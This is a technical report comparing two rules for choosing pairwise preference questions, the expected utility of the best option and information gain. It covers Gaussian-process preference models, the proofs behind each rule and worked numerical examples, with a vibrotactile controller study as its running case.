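# Expected utility of the best option versus information gain in choosing pairwise preference questions

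## Learning what a person wants from paired questions

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person values from their choices. In its simplest form, the person sees two options at a time and answers the question "do you prefer A or B?", and a program estimates their taste from the answers. It suits anything people can judge more easily than describe, such as the look of an animation or the feel of a vibration.

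In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people personalised the vibration of an Xbox controller. The vibration had four settings: overall strength, the balance between two motors, the rhythm of the pulses and the share of each cycle that a pulse fills. Each person felt two vibrations, picked one, and repeated this for a total of 40 choices, which took about 13 minutes. Even with only ten levels per setting, there would be 10,000 possible vibrations and nearly 50 million possible pairs. Forty questions can cover only a tiny fraction of those pairs, so the program has to choose which pair to ask about next.

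An acquisition rule is a formula that scores every possible question so that the program can ask the highest-scoring one. The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) is a rule that gives high scores to pairs likely to contain a very good option. Information gain is a rule that gives high scores to pairs where the person's answer should reveal the most about their preferences. Both rules calculate their scores from the same statistical model of the person.

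### Why people compare instead of scoring

People have no stable scale in their heads, which makes a score out of seven unreliable, even though it looks more informative than an answer of "A". Zhang and colleagues point out that a person may rate a vibration 5 early in a session and 3 later, after feeling a wider range, and that putting numbers on complex sensations is tiring.

The evidence mostly favours comparisons over ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when they compared. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the gap remained in a control that equalised the counts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst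 Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found the same advantage over ratings for a similar method, in which people pick the best and worst of a small set.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a more lopsided result with lawyers. It generated legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to judge them. Comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 (1 means identical order, 0 no relation), against 0.150 for scoring, and took less than half the time. The gap was narrower when counted judgment by judgment, at 0.669 against 0.542. The attorneys scored with a detailed rubric, so the result is weaker evidence about simple ratings. In a small test with five raters, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing abstract pictures was faster than rating them (13.9 seconds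 against 25.3), but that agreement was better with comparisons for some raters and with ratings for others.

Comparisons have two drawbacks. They give no absolute scale, so a person who dislikes every vibration on offer can give the same answers as one who loves them all. Each answer also provides little information. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found in experiments with online workers that comparisons were typically faster and less noisy than scores but provided less information. An A-or-B answer can carry at most one bit, and a badly chosen pair yields far less, which is why researchers are interested in choosing pairs well.

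### Latent utility and noisy answers

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a model of how the person answers. In the usual model, which Chu and Ghahramani (2005) set out in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, each option x has an unobservable number f(x), its latent utility, and the person tends to choose the option with the higher utility.

Such a number need not exist. For a finite set of options, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, it exists exactly when the person's strict preferences meet two conditions. The person never prefers both A to B and B to A. And if A is not better than C, and C is not better than B, then A is not better than B. Real people sometimes go in circles, and *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* offers a model that allows for this. EUBO and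 information gain, in their usual forms, keep the single utility and put inconsistencies down to noise:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and σ is the noise scale of the answers. If the two utilities are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either option. If they differ by σ, the person picks the better option 84% of the time, and if they differ by 2σ, about 98%. The answers become perfectly reliable as σ shrinks to zero and random as it grows without limit. Statisticians call this the probit model. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) traces it to the law of comparative judgement that Thurstone (1927) and Mosteller (1951) developed.

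Noise in the answers makes the size of utility differences matter, because a large gap produces fewer mistakes than a small one. If answers were perfectly reliable, any transformation of f that kept the order of the utilities would predict the same choices. With noise, adding a constant to f still changes nothing, and neither does multiplying both f and σ by the same positive number, but stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another would change the predicted error rates. EUBO averages utilities, which would make little sense if nothing fixed the relative sizes of their differences.

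Many papers replace the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(A) − f(B)) / λ))

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) use this version in *qEUBO*, with λ as the noise level. It follows from assuming Gumbel rather than normal noise on each utility. The two curves almost coincide when λ is about σ/1.7, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of mathematical convenience.

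The scaling of the noise causes confusion more often. Chu and Ghahramani give each option its own error with standard deviation σ, so the difference between two options has standard deviation √2σ, which appears in their formula. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, do the same and then rescale f so that the whole term equals 1. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, write √2λ in a probit model. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, write plain σ. This report does too, so σ here always means the standard deviation of the noise on the difference.

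For a single answer, the √2 only rescales the noise. When one option appears in several questions, it can matter whether the error belongs to the option or to the answer. If a draught makes 19 degrees feel colder than it is, the same error recurs in every comparison that involves 19 degrees, but the formula above treats each answer's error as independent. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons in which each option carried the same error every time it appeared. The simpler model fitted the noise as if it were preference, and its estimates were overconfident.

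### How one answer informs the rest

Forty answers can only cover 10,000 vibrations if each says something about options that the person never felt. A Gaussian process supplies the link. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, with the property that the values of f at any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the expected utility of each option. A second function, the kernel, says how strongly the utilities of any two options move together. A common choice is

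k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where s² is the variance of f at any one option and ℓ, the lengthscale, sets how far similarity reaches. Before any answers, two options one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61 in their utilities, and at three lengthscales it is about 0.01. The kernel thus encodes an assumption that taste varies smoothly, and nothing in the method guarantees that it does.

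For any pair, two numbers describe what the learner currently believes about the utility difference f(A) − f(B):

m = E[f(A)] − E[f(B)]

v = Var[f(A)] + Var[f(B)] − 2 Cov[f(A), f(B)]

Here m is the expected difference in utility, and v is the learner's uncertainty about that difference. Two nearly identical options have a small v even when the learner has little information about either, because their utilities are highly correlated. The learner predicts that the person will choose A with probability Φ(m / √(v + σ²)), where σ is the noise in the person's answers. Asking more questions can reduce v but not σ.

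Wu and Gardner derive exactly how an answer shifts the expected utility of any option x, including options outside the pair, if the learner's beliefs beforehand are Gaussian. Write τ for m / √(v + σ²) and φ for the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. After the person prefers A to B, the expected utility of x changes by

(φ(τ) / Φ(τ)) × Cov[f(x), f(A) − f(B)] / √(v + σ²)

Suppose s = σ = 1, A and B are far apart, and the learner has no answers yet, so m = 0 and v = 2. If the person chooses A, the expected utility of A rises by 0.46 and that of B falls by the same amount. The expected utility of an option one lengthscale from A and far from B rises by 0.28, even though the person has never tried it. At two lengthscales, the gain is only 0.06. The first factor is larger for more surprising answers, so an answer that contradicts the forecast changes the beliefs more than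 one that confirms it. The factor is about five times as large at τ = −1 as at τ = 1.

A toy example in Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial shows how a model can learn a preference between two options without seeing them compared. An imagined person has a favourite home temperature for each of three activities, and the model learns from comparisons between pairs of the 16 whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25. After 19 comparisons, none of which includes 18 degrees, the model gives no clear prediction of whether the person prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it gives that preference a probability close to 1, though none of the comparisons is between those two temperatures.

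A comparison shows only which utility is larger, which makes it harder to update the learner's beliefs. If the learner could observe utilities directly, with normal noise, its beliefs would stay Gaussian and the update would be simple algebra. When a person prefers A to B, a noiseless comparison rules out every function in which f(A) is below f(B), and removing part of the Gaussian leaves a skewed distribution. With noise, those functions become less likely instead of impossible, but the distribution is still skewed. Most methods therefore approximate it with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used, finds the peak of the true distribution and places there a Gaussian with the same curvature. They proved that finding the peak is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. Variational methods search a family of simpler distributions, usually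 Gaussians, for the one closest to the true distribution. Benavoli and Azzimonti argue that drawing samples from the skewed distribution is more accurate than either approach. The Gaussian approximations remain popular because they give m and v for every pair at once.

### The question loop

With these parts in place, the whole procedure is short.

1. The learner fits the Gaussian process to the answers so far. Some studies begin with a few random pairs, so that there is something to fit.
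2. The acquisition rule scores candidate pairs. Nobody can list every pair when the settings vary continuously, so Zhang and colleagues draw a random set of candidate vibrations in each round and score the pairs among them.
3. The person answers the highest-scoring question.
4. The learner adds the answer to its data, updates its beliefs and returns to step 2.
5. When the query budget (the fixed number of questions) runs out, the learner recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

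Using information gain instead of EUBO changes only step 2. For step 5, Lin and colleagues reason that if the learner had to recommend a single option now, it should choose the one with the highest expected utility for the person. Options get no bonus for being uncertain, so an untested option with a small chance of being superb loses to a reliably good one with a higher average. The chosen option may also be one the person has never seen.

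### One recommendation or a whole model

What counts as success depends on the learner's purpose. Some learners only need to find the person one good option. Others need to model all the person's preferences, because someone will later use the model to choose among options that are not yet available, as with the reward models that score chatbot replies during training.

For a single recommendation, the natural measure is simple regret, which is the utility of the truly best option minus the utility of the option the learner recommends. Computing it requires the true f, so it is used mainly in simulations, where the experimenter specifies f. Astudillo and colleagues plot its base-10 logarithm, so a drop of one unit means a tenfold fall in regret.

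One of two common measures for a whole model is held-out pair accuracy, the share of pairs not used in fitting on which the model correctly predicts the person's choice. It works with real people because it needs only their answers. Guessing scores 50%, and noise in the answers keeps even a perfect model below 100%. If every test pair differed by exactly σ, a perfect model would match 84% of answers on average. The choice of test pairs matters as much. Comparing the predicted best option with the predicted worst, as Zhang and colleagues did in one of their four test questions per person, is an easy test.

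Rank correlation compares the model's ordering of many options with the true ordering. Spearman's version, for n options without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between an option's true rank and its predicted rank. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Like simple regret it needs a known truth, or at least a trusted ranking from elsewhere.

These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. With five options, a model that puts the best one first but reverses the other four has a simple regret of zero. Its rank correlation is also zero, and it orders only four of the ten pairs correctly. A second model swaps the top two options and orders the rest correctly. Its rank correlation is 0.9 and it gets nine of the ten pairs right, but it recommends the wrong option, so its regret is the difference in utility between the top two.

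## Expected utility of the best option

EUBO suits a learner that must end with a single recommendation. Its score for a pair of options A and B is

EUBO(A, B) = E[max(f(A), f(B))]

The expected utility of the best option is the utility the person would get from keeping whichever of the two options they liked better, averaged over the learner's current beliefs.

### What the score rewards

If the learner's beliefs are Gaussian, the score has an exact formula, which Lin and colleagues derive. Write μA and μB for the expected utilities of the two options, with m and v as before for the mean and variance of their difference. Then

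EUBO(A, B) = μA Φ(m/√v) + μB Φ(−m/√v) + √v φ(m/√v)

Φ(m/√v) is the probability that A is the better option, so the first two terms weight each option's expected utility by its chance of being better. The last term is positive and increases with uncertainty about the difference. For a given v, it is largest when the two expected utilities are equal, at about 0.4√v.

Another way to write the score holds for any beliefs, Gaussian or not. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so

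EUBO(A, B) = (μA + μB)/2 + ½ E|f(A) − f(B)|

The average is high when both options look good. The gap is high when the two utilities probably lie far apart, either because one option is clearly better or because the learner knows little about the difference. The score can exceed the higher of the two expected utilities only if the learner is uncertain which option is better. If the learner already knows, the worse option pulls the average below the better option's expected utility by as much as the gap adds.

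For example, a learner may be comparing four vibrations, A, B, C and D, with independent utilities. Its estimates for A and B are fairly precise, with expected utilities of 1.0 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2 each. Its estimates for C and D are less precise, with expected utilities of 0.5 and −1.0 and a standard deviation of 1 each.

| Pair | Average of the expected utilities | Half the expected gap | EUBO |
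|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| A and D | 0.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| C and D | −0.25 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The pair A and C scores highest of the six possible pairs. C is probably worse than A, but it has a 31% chance of being better, possibly much better. The learner is as uncertain about D as about C, but D has only a 2.5% chance of beating A, so pairing it with A adds almost nothing to A's expected utility of 1.0.

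The formula also discourages questions about near-duplicates. If C were almost the same vibration as A, v would be close to zero and the score would fall back to about 1.0. The noise scale σ affects the score only through the beliefs the learner has formed from earlier answers, since it does not appear in the formula.

### Deriving the rule from the goal

Lin and colleagues start from the final recommendation, which is the option with the highest expected utility. One more answer would shift the expected utilities and might change the recommendation. The knowledge gradient is the average improvement that results:

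KG(A, B) = E[max over x of E[f(x) | new answer]] − max over x of E[f(x)]

The outer average is over the two possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities. For a learner with one question left, the pair with the highest knowledge gradient is the best question by definition. The subtracted term is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining term, V(A, B), is the expected utility of the final recommendation if the last question is about A and B.

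V takes a lot of computation because it contains one maximisation inside another. For each of the roughly 50 million pairs of vibrations, and for each of the two answers, the learner would have to update its beliefs and find the best of 10,000 options. By brute force, choosing a single question would mean computing about a trillion expected utilities, whereas EUBO needs one short formula per pair. When the settings vary continuously, the inner search is itself an optimisation problem, which the learner must solve again for each pair the outer search tries.

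Lin and colleagues say that general look-ahead methods take several minutes per question, which is too slow for a person who is waiting. Astudillo and colleagues report average times of 7 to 12 seconds for EUBO across six test problems. They suggest hiding that delay by computing the next question for each possible answer while the person is deciding.

EUBO can replace the knowledge gradient because, if the person never makes a mistake, any pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest V. Astudillo and colleagues prove this in their appendix using two inequalities.

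Whatever the answer, the learner is free to recommend the option that the person has just chosen. Without mistakes, that is the better of the two, so this simple policy earns EUBO(A, B) on average. The best possible recommendation earns at least as much:

EUBO(A, B) ≤ V(A, B)

To bound V from above, let A′ be the option that the learner would recommend if the person chose A, and B′ the one it would recommend if they chose B. The person ends up with either A′ or B′. In both cases they get at most the better of those two options, so

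V(A, B) ≤ EUBO(A′, B′)

Now let A* and B* be a pair with the highest EUBO. For any pair A and B,

V(A, B) ≤ EUBO(A′, B′) ≤ EUBO(A*, B*) ≤ V(A*, B*)

The middle step holds because no pair has a higher EUBO than A* and B*. The last step applies the argument about recommending the chosen option to A* and B*. So no question is better than comparing A* with B*. The proof needs only a best pair and finite expectations, so beliefs need not be Gaussian.

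If the chain starts with A* and B*, all its terms must be equal. So after the person answers the best question, the learner can do no better than recommend the option they chose. When the person's answers can be mistaken, the equivalence weakens to a guarantee that loosens as the noise grows. Wu and Gardner have since derived the exact knowledge gradient for noisy comparisons.

The result concerns only the top-ranked question. Suppose half of all people like strong vibrations and half like gentle ones. Each group has one excellent pattern, worth 10 to that group, and one mediocre pattern, worth 3. Each pattern is worth 0 to the other group. Comparing the two mediocre patterns reveals the person's group as surely as comparing the two excellent ones, so V is 10 for both questions. EUBO is 3 for the mediocre pair and 10 for the excellent pair.

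This matters when the learner cannot ask about every pair. Suppose we add two safe patterns, worth 6 and 5.9 to everybody, and the learner can ask only about the safe pair or the mediocre pair. EUBO scores these questions 6 and 3, so the learner asks about the safe pair, although it already knows the answer. V scores them 6 and 10. The proof fails here because the learner cannot ask about the excellent patterns, which it would recommend after hearing about the mediocre ones.

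Restrictions of this kind are common. Zhang and colleagues scored only pairs from a random sample of vibrations in each round. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) describes EUBO as commonly used and also tests versions that fix one option, either the latest one tried or the best so far, and search only for the other. Each question then needs only one new trial, but the equivalence with the knowledge gradient no longer holds in general.

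### Origins in recommender systems

The argument is older than the name EUBO. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) studies systems that show a person several products at once. The person may buy one of them, and their choice also tells the system about their taste. A set's value as a recommendation is the expected utility of whatever the person picks from it, and its value as a question is the expected utility of the system's best recommendation afterwards. The paper proves that, with error-free choices, the best set to recommend is also a best set to ask about, even though one might expect a set of safe favourites to teach the system little.

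Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, concluded that the system does not need separate phases for asking and recommending, because every question is also the best available shortlist. The person can stop whenever they see something they like. They also turned the step from A and B to A′ and B′ into a search method. The system starts with any set, replaces each option with the one it would recommend if the person chose that option, and repeats until nothing changes. If the person chooses without error, no round makes the set worse, but the search can stop at a set that is not the best.

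The equivalence saves computing time. In the reported timings with 506 products, an exact search for the best question took two weeks. An exact search for the best recommendation set, which by the theorem is equally good as a question, took two days. Repeated replacement took 0.05 seconds.

In the full account, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) add that for any question that includes a product the system cannot supply, some question made up entirely of real products is at least as valuable. This is useful because, as they note, behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical products. They also note that their measure for error-free choices is the same as "expected max", an earlier criterion for choosing shortlists.

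Lin and colleagues carried the idea over to Gaussian processes and gave EUBO its name. In their problem, the person compares the outcomes of slow experiments, some of which the learner has only predicted. Astudillo and colleagues applied the rule directly to the options and extended it to questions with q options:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q))]

The equivalence proof still works for sets of q options, with q possible answers instead of two, but the simple formula applies only to pairs. BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta, uses the exact formula for pairs. For larger sets, it repeatedly samples the q utilities from the learner's beliefs, takes the largest value in each sample and averages the results. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, with error-free choices, an extra option adds less value the larger the set already is. This limits how far a greedy search, which adds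 one option at a time, can fall short of the best set.

### Why expected improvement can stall

Expected improvement is a close relative of EUBO that can fail badly with comparisons. It comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of something costly to test, where the learner can measure f directly. There it scores a setting by the average amount by which a new measurement would beat the best value so far. Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020), in *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*, adapted such rules to comparisons. For a pair, the score is

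EI(A, B) = E[max(0, max(f(A), f(B)) − I)]

Here I is the highest expected utility among the options that have already appeared in a question. The option with that utility is the incumbent.

Subtracting I alone would not change which pair is chosen, because it lowers every pair's EUBO by the same amount. The two rules differ because one also replaces negative values with zero. Early on, I is low, so the better option in a pair usually exceeds it and the two rules choose similar questions. As I rises, their choices differ more.

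If the learner knows the incumbent's utility almost exactly, adding the incumbent to a question contributes almost nothing to expected improvement, since an option cannot improve on itself. This makes sense for direct measurements, because measuring the incumbent again would be wasteful. But a comparison reveals only how one option compares with another, so the learner generally has to compare a new option with the incumbent to find out whether the new option is better.

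Astudillo and colleagues prove that this behavior can last forever. In a version of their example, the options are the incumbent, worth 0, two newcomers, and a fourth option worth −1. With probability 0.3 both newcomers are good, worth 1 and ½. Otherwise both are bad, worth −½ and −1. In either case, it is unknown which newcomer has which value. The person makes mistakes at a fixed rate.

Expected improvement is 0.3 for comparing the two newcomers and 0.225 for comparing either with the incumbent, so the learner compares the newcomers. The answer gives some evidence about which newcomer is better but none about whether they are good or bad. The same comparison therefore scores highest again, however many questions the learner asks. The learner keeps recommending the incumbent, and its expected regret stays at 0.3. EUBO is −0.05 for comparing the newcomers and 0.225 for comparing either with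 the incumbent, so a learner using EUBO starts by comparing a newcomer with the incumbent.

The problem also appears in a less contrived simulation. Astudillo and colleagues used a standard test function with seven settings and began with many comparisons between one good option and random others. This resembles the situation of a company trying to improve a product it knows well. Regret stopped falling under expected improvement but kept falling under EUBO.

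### What the convergence theorem covers

Astudillo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected simple regret of EUBO is o(1/n), where n is the number of questions. This means that n times the regret tends to zero, so the regret eventually falls faster than 1/n. The theorem applies to questions with two options drawn from a finite set, and it needs three further conditions:

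- Two different options never have exactly the same utility.
- There is a fixed probability above ½ with which the person picks the better option, at the very least, in every pair.
- At every stage, the expected amount by which one option beats another (counted as zero when it loses) stays between two fixed positive multiples of its probability of winning.

The proof tracks the learner's uncertainty about the order of all the options. If the current recommendation might be wrong, the pair with the highest EUBO must be one in which either option could turn out better. Asking about that pair then reduces the uncertainty, on average, by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Since uncertainty cannot fall below zero, the sum of these probabilities over all questions is finite, and so is the sum of the expected regrets.

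The published proof has a small gap here. It relies on the finite total alone to show that the probability of a wrong recommendation shrinks faster than 1/n, but a sequence with increasingly rare spikes can have a finite total without shrinking that fast. The theorem still holds because an extra answer never raises the expected regret, and a sequence that never rises and has a finite total must shrink faster than 1/n.

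A more serious limitation is that the conditions exclude the usual model of preferences. With a Gaussian process and probit or logistic noise, two utilities can be arbitrarily close, which makes the person's answer arbitrarily close to a coin toss. The probability of a correct answer therefore has no lower bound above ½ that holds for every pair. Astudillo and colleagues give two settings that qualify. In one, the gaps between utilities have fixed lower and upper limits. In the other, the prior can be a Gaussian process, but the person errs equally often on every pair. Their experiments combine a Gaussian process with logistic noise, so the theorem does not apply to them, though EUBO may well converge there too.

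The theorem's guarantee is also weak for short sessions. The guaranteed reduction in uncertainty contains a factor of 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of options, so with 10,000 vibrations and 40 questions, the theorem guarantees almost no reduction.

### Optimal for one question and one recommendation

Because EUBO is equivalent to the knowledge gradient, it is optimal when only one question remains. Most learners have more than one left, and EUBO can then choose a poor first question because it selects each question as if it were the last.

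Suppose there are four equally common kinds of people. Four special patterns are each worth 10 to a different kind and 0 to the others. Two plain patterns are worth less: one is worth 1 to kinds 1 and 2, the other is worth 1 to kinds 3 and 4, and both are worth 0 to everyone else. People answer without mistakes and toss a coin when two patterns are worth the same to them. With one question left, comparing two special patterns and comparing the two plain ones both lead to a final recommendation worth 5 on average. EUBO scores the special comparison 5 and the plain one 1, so the learner asks about two special patterns.

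With two questions left, the learner does better to compare the plain patterns first. The answer narrows the person down to two kinds, and the second question determines which one, so the final recommendation is worth 10. If the learner compares two special patterns first, three kinds of people remain possible after the answer. One more question cannot separate all three, so the final recommendation is worth at most 7.5.

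Planning the whole sequence would avoid this mistake, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers multiplies with every question. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) note in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that choosing questions could be treated as a sequential decision problem, but they look only one step ahead, as most work does. There is some evidence that looking further ahead helps. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) chooses a batch of measurements that would be good together, takes one of them, then plans again. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, it outperformed one-step rules and ran only slightly slower. Those experiments used direct measurements, so they only suggest that EUBO loses much by ignoring later questions.

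EUBO is also limited by its goal, because V counts only the utility of the recommended option. Suppose the learner becomes certain that one of the 10,000 vibrations is the best. Every pair that includes it has an EUBO equal to its expected utility, and no other pair scores higher. A learner using EUBO can therefore keep comparing that vibration with others, even though it can already predict an error-free person's answers and the order of the remaining 9,999 may be almost entirely unknown.

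## Information gain

To find out how a person ranks all 10,000 vibrations, and not only which one is best, a learner needs to measure its remaining uncertainty about the ranking. Information gain uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.

### Entropy and mutual information

For an event with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits because its outcome is certain. For a quantity with more possible values, the entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the values, where p is the probability of each.

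Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random and flips it. Before the flip, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. Tails has a probability of ¼ and proves that the coin is fair, leaving 0 bits. Heads has a probability of ¾ and raises the probability of the two-headed coin to ⅔, leaving 0.92 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the flip provides 0.31 bits of information about the coin.

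Starting from the flip gives the same number. Heads has a probability of ¾, so the flip has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Someone who knew which coin it was would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the flip if the coin was fair and none if it was two-headed, or 0.5 bits on average. The difference is 0.31 bits. Mutual information always has this symmetry, and the usual way of computing information gain depends on it.

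### From the entropy of f to the entropy of an answer

Write y for the person's answer to a question about A and B. The information gain about the utility function f is the expected fall in its entropy:

IG(A, B) = H[f] − E[H[f | y]]

As in the knowledge gradient, the average is over the two possible answers. The total uncertainty about f and y together is the same whichever of them the learner finds out first, so

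H[y] + E[H[f | y]] = H[f] + E[H[y | f]]

Rearranging gives

H[f] − E[H[f | y]] = H[y] − E[H[y | f]]

The information an answer gives about f is therefore the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy it would still have if the learner knew f. Houlsby and colleagues call this form Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). The information gain is large when the utility functions the learner still finds plausible each predict an answer confidently but disagree about which one.

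The original form is almost unusable. The function f has a value for every option, so its entropy involves 10,000 correlated numbers, and if the settings vary continuously, f has infinitely many values and its entropy is poorly defined. As with the knowledge gradient, the learner would also have to update its beliefs for both answers to every pair, about 100 million times per question. BALD needs only the learner's current beliefs, and the entropy of a two-valued answer has a one-line formula.

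With Gaussian beliefs, the score depends only on m, v and σ:

IG(A, B) = h(Φ(m / √(v + σ²))) − E[h(Φ((m + √v z) / σ))]

Here z is a standard normal variable, so m + √v z ranges over the plausible utility differences. The first term is the predicted entropy, which includes both the learner's ignorance and the noise in the person's answers. The second term is the noise entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the true difference.

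The noise entropy has no exact formula. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that h(Φ(x)) is very close to the bell curve exp(−x²/(π ln 2)), with an error below 0.003. Averaging one bell curve over another is easy, and gives

E[h(Φ((m + √v z) / σ))] ≈ Cσ / √(v + C²σ²) × exp(−m² / (2(v + C²σ²)))

where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04, and σ can take any value.

This shortcut is much less of a problem than the Gaussian approximation of the beliefs. On a medical classification dataset, Houlsby and colleagues measured how much of the information available from the best question the learner lost by choosing with an approximate score. It lost 0.16% with the bell curve alone. Replacing accurate sampling of the beliefs with a Laplace approximation lost about 42%, while expectation propagation, a more careful Gaussian approximation, lost about 8%. One classification dataset is weak evidence about the size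 of the loss with comparisons, but the result is a reason for caution because Zhang and colleagues and the standard pairwise model in BoTorch both use the Laplace approximation.

BALD also works when the learner's beliefs are not Gaussian, as long as the learner can sample from them. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) model a person's trade-offs between objectives as a set of weights. They sample many possible sets of weights and compute the probability of each answer under each one. The entropy of the averaged probabilities gives the predicted entropy, and the average of the entropies under each sample gives the noise entropy.

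### Why an uncertain answer can teach nothing

A question with a completely unpredictable answer can be worthless. The table shows four pairs, with σ = 1 and all entropies in bits.

| Pair | m | v | Predicted entropy | Noise entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied near tie | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Two unfamiliar options | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar, with a slight favourite | 1 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
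| Clear favourite | 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The learner cannot predict the answer for the near tie or for the two unfamiliar options. The near tie's two utilities are already known to be almost equal, so the answer is mostly noise. For the unfamiliar options, much of the uncertainty about the answer comes from uncertainty about f, which the answer can reduce. The pair with a slight favourite has a more predictable answer than the near tie but is about 100 times as informative.

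An older rule, maximum entropy sampling, uses only the predicted entropy. Houlsby and colleagues tested it on an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. It performed poorly because it did not distinguish noisy points from informative ones. Maximum entropy sampling and information gain are identical when answers contain no noise, since the noise entropy is then zero.

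The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the learner's estimate of the noise. Zhang and colleagues let the noise scale depend on people's stated confidence, but people gave this only after answering, so the learner had to assume one fixed noise scale for every pair when choosing a question.

### Information about what?

The same calculation works for any unknown quantity ψ:

I(ψ; y) = H[y] − E[H[y | ψ]]

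The choice of ψ can change which question is best. Suppose a person who always answers correctly has not yet said which of two excellent vibrations they prefer, or which of two unpleasant ones is worse. The learner assigns a probability of 50% to each possible answer and treats the two questions as independent. BALD scores each question at 1 bit. If ψ is the identity of the best option, the question about the excellent pair still scores 1 bit, but the one about the unpleasant pair scores zero.

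Information about the whole function is a sensible goal when nobody knows how the model will be used, which is one reason Houlsby and colleagues give for it. But it also counts information about irrelevant options. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A learner must predict a function's values for inputs between 0 and 1, but measures it at M, 2M, 3M, up to M². As M grows, the measurements become unrelated to each other and to the function's values between 0 and 1. Each measurement still provides about half a bit about the function, so the total information grows without limit, while the information about the predictions falls to zero.

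Their example uses direct measurements on an endless line, whereas vibration settings have limits. But they also found the problem in practice. As they enlarged the pool of inputs BALD could choose from, its predictions got worse because a larger pool contained more obscure inputs.

### Information about the best option

Some information-gain rules are designed to find the best option, as EUBO is. They began in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where options are measured directly. *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes three of them. Entropy search scores a measurement by how much information it gives about x*, the location of the best option. Predictive entropy search computes the same quantity using the entropy of the measurement, as BALD does. Max-value entropy search uses information about the best option's utility instead of its location.

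Nguyen, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, adapted predictive entropy search to comparisons and called the result multinomial predictive entropy search (MPES). For a pair, the score is

MPES(A, B) = H[y] − E[H[y | x*]]

This is BALD with x* in place of f. Computing it takes four steps:

1. The learner draws many possible utility functions from its beliefs and finds the best option in each. Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 functions and 20 candidates for the best option.
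2. It groups the functions by their best option. The share of functions in each group estimates the probability that this option is the best.
3. Within each group, it averages the probability that the person would choose A over B.
4. It computes the entropy of the overall prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the groups' predictions.

In a one-dimensional example, Nguyen and colleagues found that MPES gave high scores to pairs in which both options had high expected utilities, and to pairs in which one option had a high expected utility and the other was far from anything the person had compared. EUBO favours similar pairs, so a benchmark in which EUBO beats BALD does not show that EUBO is better than information gain in general. In their benchmarks, MPES beat two earlier rules for finding the best option.

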